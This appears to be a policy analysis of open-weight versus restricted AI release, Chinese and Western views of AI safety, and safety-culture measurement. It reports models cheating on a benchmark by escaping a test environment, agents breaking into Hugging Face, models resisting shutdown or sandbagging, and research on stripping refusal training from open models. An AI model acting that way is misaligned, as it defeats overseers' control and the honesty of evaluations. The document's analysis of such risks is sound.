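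In Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and altered versions are hard to trace. But they thought closed models were risky too, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Dario Amodei replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also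 called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Mark Zuckerberg argued for "personal superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals. He set out the idea in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August.

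None of these documents proposes a blanket ban on publishing weights. They differ mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has a capable model, and on whether a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing it.

### The case for open weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can examine its inner workings, look for hidden faults and test repairs without the developer's permission, whereas customers of a closed service see only the model's answers. The signatories compared this to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which programmers worldwide check and improve.

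The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. Programmers can find mistakes by reading source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. A repaired model also helps only the people who switch to it, and criminals who prefer the faulty version can keep using it.

Open weights also give defenders the same tools as attackers. A hospital with two IT staff can run an open model on its own machines, give it confidential code, and search for flaws without a filter wrongly flagging the work as criminal. Zuckerberg cited Hugging Face, which he said had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. If he meant the July breach, open models helped repair damage done by a closed developer's agents.

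Zuckerberg's broader argument is against concentrating power. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He expects AI agents with many owners to check one another in much the same way. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This is a serious objection to restricted release, because a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it.

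But publishing weights only partly shares power. Meta says its largest open model will run on two top-end Mac Studio desktop computers, but a company with a data centre can run thousands of copies at once. Zuckerberg accepts that computing power matters, and wants most of it to serve people's own goals. He also expects many people to get their personal superintelligence as a free service from Meta, which would give them access to it but not the weights.

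### The case for restricted release

A company that finds criminals using its closed model can improve the filters, ban their accounts or withdraw the model altogether. If it has published the weights, it can do none of these for copies that people have already downloaded. This applies to misalignment as well as misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train a better-behaved successor but could not recall K3.

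Companies that run closed models can also watch for suspicious patterns, such as a customer who splits a dangerous task into fifty innocent-looking questions, but nobody can monitor a model running on a stranger's computer. Each person who wants to misuse a closed model has to get past its safeguards, whereas once one skilled person strips them out of an open model and posts the altered version online, others can use it. People share jailbreaks for closed models too, but the company can usually block one once it notices.

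Amodei doubts that wide access will generally favour defenders, and his best example is biology. He worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can patch millions of computers overnight.

Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology than about hacking. He says people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though he admits there are few precedents. He wants governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and he would change strategy if harmful examples emerged. That change would come too late for weights that were already public. The argument for open weights is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology. Even for hacking, it depends on people installing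 software fixes, which many hospitals and small businesses do slowly.

### How long do the safeguards last?

In the last stages of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is easy to undo in open models. Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported in *Badllama 3* (2024) that removing it took one minute on a single chip for the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3 and 30 minutes for a much larger version. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack were often enough to defeat safeguards that other researchers had designed to survive tampering.

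Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than earlier kinds of safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models on data from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation.

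Filtering training data evidently does less against hacking, since removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training left most of its hacking ability intact. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts as a promising alternative. Most of the published evidence on how durable filtering is comes from models far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is a poor guide to whether filtering would keep working in a model that can work out much of the missing knowledge.

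### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Keeping a closed model's weights secret delays the spread of its abilities until open models match it. The research group Epoch AI's estimates of that delay fell from roughly a year in late 2024 to about three months in October 2025. In July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

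On some tasks, open-weight models have almost caught up with closed ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 per cent. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were public. Moonshot says the model still trails the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. But it scored more than twice as high on the company's hacking test as Kimi K3, released about three months earlier.

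Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do, and by its own figures it succeeded. The published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, while a version with the hacking material left in scored above it. But a criminal could download DeepSeek's model instead. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one developer's decision to release can undo the restraint of others.

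A delay of a few months can still give defenders time to repair software flaws, as Anthropic intended with Mythos. The same delay would help much less against a new virus, because a vaccine takes longer to develop, test and distribute than a software update.

### Companies that changed their minds

Meta used to be the best-known American advocate of open weights, and published its Llama models for anyone to download. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights (Fortune, 2026).

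Meta then returned to open release for some of its models. In August it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop, according to Nolan (2026) in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model. But it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights.

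OpenAI has changed its position on releasing weights more than once. In 2019 it delayed publishing the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, published it later that year, and then kept its main language models closed. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's open R1 model drew wide attention, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That August the company published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but it still keeps its strongest models closed.

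Chinese developers do not all publish the weights of their best models either. Alibaba has released many open models in its Qwen series, but Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Alibaba had done the same with Qwen3-Max a year earlier. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model.

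Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba all publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. They disagree more about how capable a model has to be before they should withhold its weights than about whether to publish weights at all.

### How much of this is business?

Most companies' positions suit their business. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Microsoft rents out computers that customers can use to run open models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue because it did not sell access to models. Anthropic sells access, so every good free model competes with it. Its refusal to sign the letter added to accusations that it was using safety to defend that business.

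Positions on distillation follow a similar pattern. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg, whose company has been trying to catch up, argues that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Anthropic's arguments have also changed somewhat with its situation. In June 2026 an American export-control order restricted its model Fable 5. The company objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the ability that worried officials. The Next Web pointed out that the open-weights letter similarly argues that restricting one capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules without eliminating the ability. The two positions can be consistent, because closed models have safeguards that open ones lack. But Anthropic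 gave more weight to the argument that an ability is available elsewhere when its own product was at stake.

Self-interest explains some decisions less well. Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese open models, though he acknowledged that a ban would protect American companies from competition. Moonshot deliberately weakened its own product. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder is harder to interpret, because withholding it protects Meta's commercial lead as well as the public. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, since it did not ask them to publish anything. Business interest probably explains which models a company publishes better than it explains what its leaders believe about the danger.

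### What would count as proof of safety?

When a developer restricts access to a model, safety depends on the whole service, including the model, the filters, the monitoring and the company's power to ban accounts. If it publishes the weights instead, protection has to come from the weights themselves or from society's defences. Developers taking these two approaches would therefore look for different evidence of safety if a model might help a novice make a dangerous virus.

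| Question | Restricted release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| What do testers examine? | The service with its safeguards switched on | The model after experts have tried to strip its safeguards and restore missing knowledge |
| What result is good enough? | Novices rarely get dangerous help, and the company catches those who try | Novices do little better than they could with tools already available |
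| Which defences count? | Filters, monitoring, vetting of users, security around the weights | Gaps in the model's knowledge, controls on dangerous materials, vaccines |
| What if the evidence proves wrong? | The company tightens the safeguards or withdraws the model | The company can warn people and change its next model, but the copies remain |

Some invented numbers show how the same model could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 100 chance with its full help. A standard allows a release to double the unaided chance, to 1 in 5,000. If the safeguards of a closed service stop 99 per cent of novices, the average chance is:

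0.01 × 1/100 + 0.99 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/5,000

The closed service barely meets the limit. If the developer published the weights and somebody removed the safeguards, the chance would be 1 in 100, fifty times the limit. To meet the limit with its weights published, the model would have to be much less helpful even with its safeguards removed.

OpenAI tried to supply this kind of proof for its open models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues describe how the company trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the model. The copy still stayed below the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. The proof holds only as long as nobody finds a much better way to retrain the model.

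In April, Meta judged that Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached its "high risk" category before safeguards. It released the model inside its own assistant because the safeguards, including refusals, addressed the danger. That reasoning is sound for a service but would not justify publishing the same weights. For the open version in October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) cites extra safety training and says the model met the company's thresholds for release, with a full evaluation report to follow. Extra safety training is fairly weak evidence by itself, because people have quickly removed it from other models. A test of the model without that training would be much more informative.

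A common standard could easily favour one philosophy by accident. If it required every developer to monitor users and be able to withdraw a model, no open model could pass, however harmless. If it required a model to be safe with all its safeguards removed, Anthropic could not offer Mythos even to vetted hospitals. A fairer rule would limit the danger to the public and require testers to examine each model in the form attackers could get. For a closed model, testers would have to account for the chance that somebody steals the weights.

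Such a rule would still need a fixed baseline, as the biology thresholds do. Otherwise, one careless release could make the next easier to justify. Developers would also have to agree on when to produce the evidence. Amodei wants tests before release, while the signatories of the July letter favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's release criteria. He would also give the government early copies of models during training, but he opposes a rigid review timetable for every release.

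Waiting for demonstrated harm can work for a closed service, because the company can still act on what it learns. It works badly for open weights, because by the time harm shows that a model should not have been published, the developer can no longer take it back. European law partly reflects this difference. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

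## Do Chinese and Western developers mean the same thing by AI safety?

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so what Chinese companies consider dangerous affects everyone else. Their views are hard to compare with Western ones because Chinese uses one common word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", as in food safety and national security. A Chinese sentence about AI *anquan* can therefore be about an accident, an attack or a threat to the state, and translators have to choose between the two English words.

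Both translations of *anquan* appear on the cover of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, a Chinese committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. The word is translated as "safety" in the framework's English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

Chinese officials use *anquan* for several hazards that have little to do with an AI system escaping human control. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, released standards that list 31 main *anquan* risks. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, notes that the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. One set of sample questions, partly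 written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity.

In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, used the word for a foreign threat. He called for stronger AI security because American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A think tank close to the security services has also counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a risk to national security, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

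The related word *kekong*, "controllable", is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a July 2026 collection of expert comments, that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a model that runs on Chinese chips is more controllable than one that runs on American chips, even if nobody can predict what either will do.

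Even "loss of control" has two meanings within one official document, version 2.0 of TC260's framework, published in September 2025. One is the loss of control over dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nuclear or biological weapon, which is a misuse risk because terrorists could get this knowledge from an AI system. The other is AI systems escaping human control.

English speakers also use "safety" loosely. An American company's safety work may include preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide and an agent from escaping its test environment. Western companies also disagree about which hazards matter, so a difference between a Chinese and an American developer may not reflect a difference between their countries.

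### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). The commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, let outsiders oversee their work, and research the safety of AI agents and robots.

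In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this pledge with one that mostly Western companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the wording was identical, and he thought the Seoul pledge had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

| Subject | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul pledge, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
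| Tests for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes |
| Staff or structures responsible for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | More comprehensive | Less comprehensive |
| Safety of open-source projects | A specific promise | No comparable promise |
| Danger thresholds, and what to do if a model crosses one | Little emphasis | The main purpose |

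The last row shows the most important difference. A company could find in its tests that a model was dangerous and still release it without breaking the Chinese pledge. Singer suggests that thresholds may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it supported AI, after a crackdown on technology companies. Their absence therefore need not mean that the signatories doubted the danger.

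The Chinese pledge may also be less voluntary than it looks. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and a similar joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to expect the government to turn their promises into law, much as American nuclear utilities knew that a federal regulator backed INPO. CAICT also asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used to test their models, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. The companies' answers would be better evidence of their practice than the pledge.

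The closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework came from a laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers both misuse and loss of control. Under the framework, developers should strengthen their safeguards if a model crosses a "yellow line" and suspend its development or release if it crosses a "red line".

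The laboratory then tested leading models of the time and found that none had crossed a red line. Some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. Western companies were also finding it hard to rule out biological dangers. The laboratory's framework supplies the thresholds that the companies' pledge lacks, but it does not bind any company, and its first results are now too old to show much about current models.

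Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that other state-backed institutions run tests ranging from checking for answers that harm China's image to checking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. They cautioned that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which scientists and policy experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association itself mainly represents China abroad and does not test models.

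Chinese companies' low scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are only limited evidence about their safety. The institute says its index rewards self-governance and disclosure, which matter less where the state already regulates. Its 2026 reviewers, however, called deference to government "complete passivity". The fairer view probably depends on the hazard. China's binding rules cover political content thoroughly, so a company that follows them has little more to do on that subject. The rules require much less on weapons or loss of control, so a company that waits for instructions may be doing very little about those hazards. A company may also be doing a good deal in private, which a score based on disclosure would not reflect.

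### What officials say about loss of control

China's official concern about AI escaping control dates back to at least September 2024. Version 1.0 of the framework, published that month, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence might come first. The Straits Times reports that an expert interpretation on the regulator's website later described the aim as guarding against threats to human survival.

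According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), version 2.0 recommends that developers leave sensitive weapons data out of training to keep that knowledge from terrorists. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Alibaba and Huawei were among its contributors.

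These remedies resemble Western ones, but one-click control would not reach copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. The drafters recognised that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy that Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

The framework is guidance rather than law, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which matter most to the Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer note that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they expected that to continue. They still thought the framework was aimed mostly at Chinese regulators and developers rather than foreign audiences, because earlier guidance had led quickly to new standards. TC260 followed version 1.0 with a draft plan for technical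 standards just four months later. According to Concordia AI, the plan included a proposed guide to safeguards against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone was writing it.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the release took place at an annual cybersecurity event, so it was not a reply to him. In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction might escape their control. TC260 also discussed reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly on tests, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Amodei had given much the same reasons for slowing down, but TC260 did not recommend a slowdown and described promoting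 AI innovation as the first priority.

President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and said AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati described this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Xi had raised the risk in January, but about future technologies in general.

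Arcesati thought the phrase probably meant AI systems misbehaving, and that Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. But she thought it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment as Western safety researchers understand it. An essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. People could lose this kind of control by letting a perfectly obedient model make all their decisions.

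Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, linked the change of tone to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, the danger is nearer, and China has more to gain from showing foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

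Officials have since used stronger language. In November 2026, an article in the same theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

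### Do they share a concern or only a vocabulary?

Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Sheehan, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that the ambiguous official term for AI safety has begun to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. Jack Clark of Anthropic went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us", a claim the China Media Project quotes and disputes.

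Its researcher Alex Colville argued in 2025 that Westerners were reading their own meaning into the December pledge. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards that put political risks first, so they probably meant something similar by "AI safety" in the pledge. No company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and meeting those standards.

To test what the standards produce, Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and described the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also praised the government's work. Asked about Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no "democratization process" existed there.

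This is good evidence that Chinese developers build political control into their models, and that they have to. It is weaker evidence about their views on catastrophic risk, because a company can censor answers about Taiwan and also worry about engineered viruses. Colville accepted that dialogue on catastrophic risks was worthwhile. He wrote before Xi's speech and version 3.0 of the framework, which make it harder to argue that Chinese officials have no concept of AI escaping control. His doubts about priorities remain reasonable, because companies must follow the political rules but mostly don't have to act on the warnings about human survival.

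Official statements will not settle the dispute, because each side can find ones that suit it. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled its list of Chinese quotations specifically to show that China is willing to cooperate. Rules and conduct would be more informative. If the regulator refused to approve a model that gave acceptable answers about Taiwan but helped a novice make a virus, that would show that catastrophic misuse counts as a safety problem in practice. Repeated approvals of such models would support Colville's view.

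Outsiders could also extend Colville's experiment by asking the same models about dangerous pathogens. If the models deflected political questions but answered those about pathogens, their developers would evidently be worried mainly about displeasing the state. If the models refused both, that would show concern about misuse, but not about loss of control. The best evidence of concern about loss of control would be a developer delaying a profitable model because the model had deceived its testers or resisted correction. Moonshot made a similar sacrifice when it weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that decision concerned misuse.

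Chinese executives have said less than officials. Z.ai is the most forthcoming of the Chinese developers, and its chief executive signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence until it could be made safe. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie sees self-improving AI as both a critical route to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. The company nevertheless wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who adds that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI, but not AI far beyond that. If so, they could share Western concerns about today's agents while finding talk of extinction far-fetched.

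Tang also disagrees with Anthropic about what makes AI secure. He believes security comes from openness rather than barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). At least one incident supports him. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models had proved less useful. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg makes much the same argument as Tang, so this disagreement does not divide China from the West.

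### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

Chinese officials rejected Amodei's proposal within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

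They objected largely to the terms. Amodei had asked for Chinese cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricted China's computing power. A government that feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does might still have refused those terms.

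Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, shows that someone can worry about existential risk from AI and also suspect American developers of commercial motives. In April 2025 she called for China and the United States to build trust so that they could address the existential risks of AI. In September 2026 she responded to Amodei's essay by pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, made the commercial accusation at greater length. It accepted that there were legitimate safety concerns, but said the American executives' real motive was to keep their dominance of the market. Some American critics of Anthropic had said the same.

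In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) described a forum in Hong Kong where the slowdown came up again. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are close to the systems Amodei fears most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because a regulator would need to identify the dangerous systems before they escaped their limits.

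The coverage of China's response quotes officials, academics and state media, but no executive from the frontier developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. This doesn't show what those companies' leaders believe. Endorsing Amodei's plan would have meant contradicting two ministries and supporting restrictions on their own chip supply, so executives who shared his fears would have had as much reason to keep quiet as those who thought them absurd.

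Gong also proposed a practical way to find out how far the two countries agree. After a summit in September, China and the United States announced a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong wants them to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents developers must report. Officials would have to decide, for instance, whether to include cases where a model breaks out of a test but does no damage.

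## How can safety culture be measured, and how do the companies compare?

Pledges and official statements, Chinese or Western, are weak evidence of what staff do when a release date is close and a test result looks odd. The nuclear power and aviation industries have been trying to measure this kind of behavior for about forty years. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures it at frontier AI developers, so comparisons of their safety cultures rest mostly on documents.

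### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

The term "safety culture" comes from the investigation of the Chernobyl disaster. In April 1986, operators at the Soviet power station disabled several safety systems to complete a test, and the reactor exploded. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term that year to describe what the plant had lacked. In 1992 the group put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on officials who had known about its flaws without properly warning the operators, so the poor safety culture extended well beyond the operators themselves.

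The management scholar Edgar Schein described organisational culture in 1985 as having three layers. The surface layer is what a visitor can see, such as manuals and organisation charts. The second is the values an organisation professes, and the deepest is the assumptions that staff take for granted, for example about whether a manager who says "stop if you're worried" means it. An AI company's published safety framework belongs to the upper two layers. The assumptions matter most under pressure, and outsiders can rarely see them.

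Surveys are an attempt to measure safety culture more directly, by asking staff what they experience. In 1980 Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, published a study of 400 workers in 20 factories. He asked how seriously managers took safety and whether working safely helped or hurt a person's chances of promotion. Factories whose workers gave more favourable answers tended to get higher ratings from safety inspectors. Zohar called what he had measured "safety climate", meaning how much priority staff say their organisation gives to safety.

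The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied aviation and other fields, classified organisations by how they treat bad news. In a "pathological" organisation managers punish people who report it, in a "bureaucratic" one they tend to ignore it, and in a "generative" one they train people to report it and then act on the reports. Researchers working with the oil company Shell later expanded this into a five-step scale. Its middle step, "calculative", describes a company that collects a lot of safety data and fills in every form, but treats completing the paperwork as the goal.

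Airlines also use line operations safety audits, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the crew's mistakes and how they handle them, without recording names. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses. Both methods record what people did, so they depend less on what staff think of their employer.

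### Is the culture shared?

An average score can hide the fact that staff disagree. Researchers check for this with a within-group agreement index:

r = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the staff's answers to a question, and σ² is the variance expected if everyone answered at random. On a five-point scale, σ² = (5² − 1)/12 = 2. If s² is 0.5, r is 0.75. Researchers conventionally treat values of r above about 0.7 as enough agreement to call the climate shared.

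Suppose an AI company asks staff whether managers would delay a release over a safety concern. Its safety researchers average 2 out of 5, and an equal number of product engineers average 4. Each group agrees internally, with a variance of 0.5 and an agreement index of 0.75. Across the company, the average is 3, which represents neither group, and the variance is 1.5, which lowers the index to 0.25.

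The result depends on how much variance random answers are assumed to have. Many people tend to give favourable answers out of politeness or loyalty. If that habit alone would reduce the variance to 1, an observed variance of 0.5 gives an index of only 0.5. Strong agreement can also mean that everyone is afraid to criticise the company.

### Do climate scores predict accidents?

Safety climate scores predict injuries modestly. Reviews that pool many studies usually find that groups with better scores have fewer injuries, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.25, the scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. Injuries also affect the scores. Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 review that injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted injuries, presumably because an accident lowers staff's opinion of their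 managers.

Most of this evidence concerns fairly common injuries such as falls and burns, because catastrophes are too rare to study statistically. BP's focus on such injuries did not prevent the Texas City explosion. A good safety climate score at an AI company would be mildly reassuring about everyday carelessness, but nobody knows how much it would reveal about the chance of losing control of a model.

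### What exists for AI companies

The broadest comparison is the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, which range from risk assessment to governance. Seven reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew about, on a scale from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute then averaged the grades. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also answered a survey.

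Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria, three of which concern culture: whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk, whether the framework builds awareness of risk into daily work, and whether staff can safely report problems. Together, these three make up only 2.5 per cent of a framework's total score.

| Company | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | Index's rating of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Framework: risk culture | Framework: speaking up | Framework: all three culture criteria |
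|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 5.7 | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 5.4 | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 5.6 | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 0.5 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
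| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.5 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Anthropic ranks first in both. However, the framework ratings are based on its May 2025 policy, so they do not reflect its February 2026 decision to drop the promise to pause.

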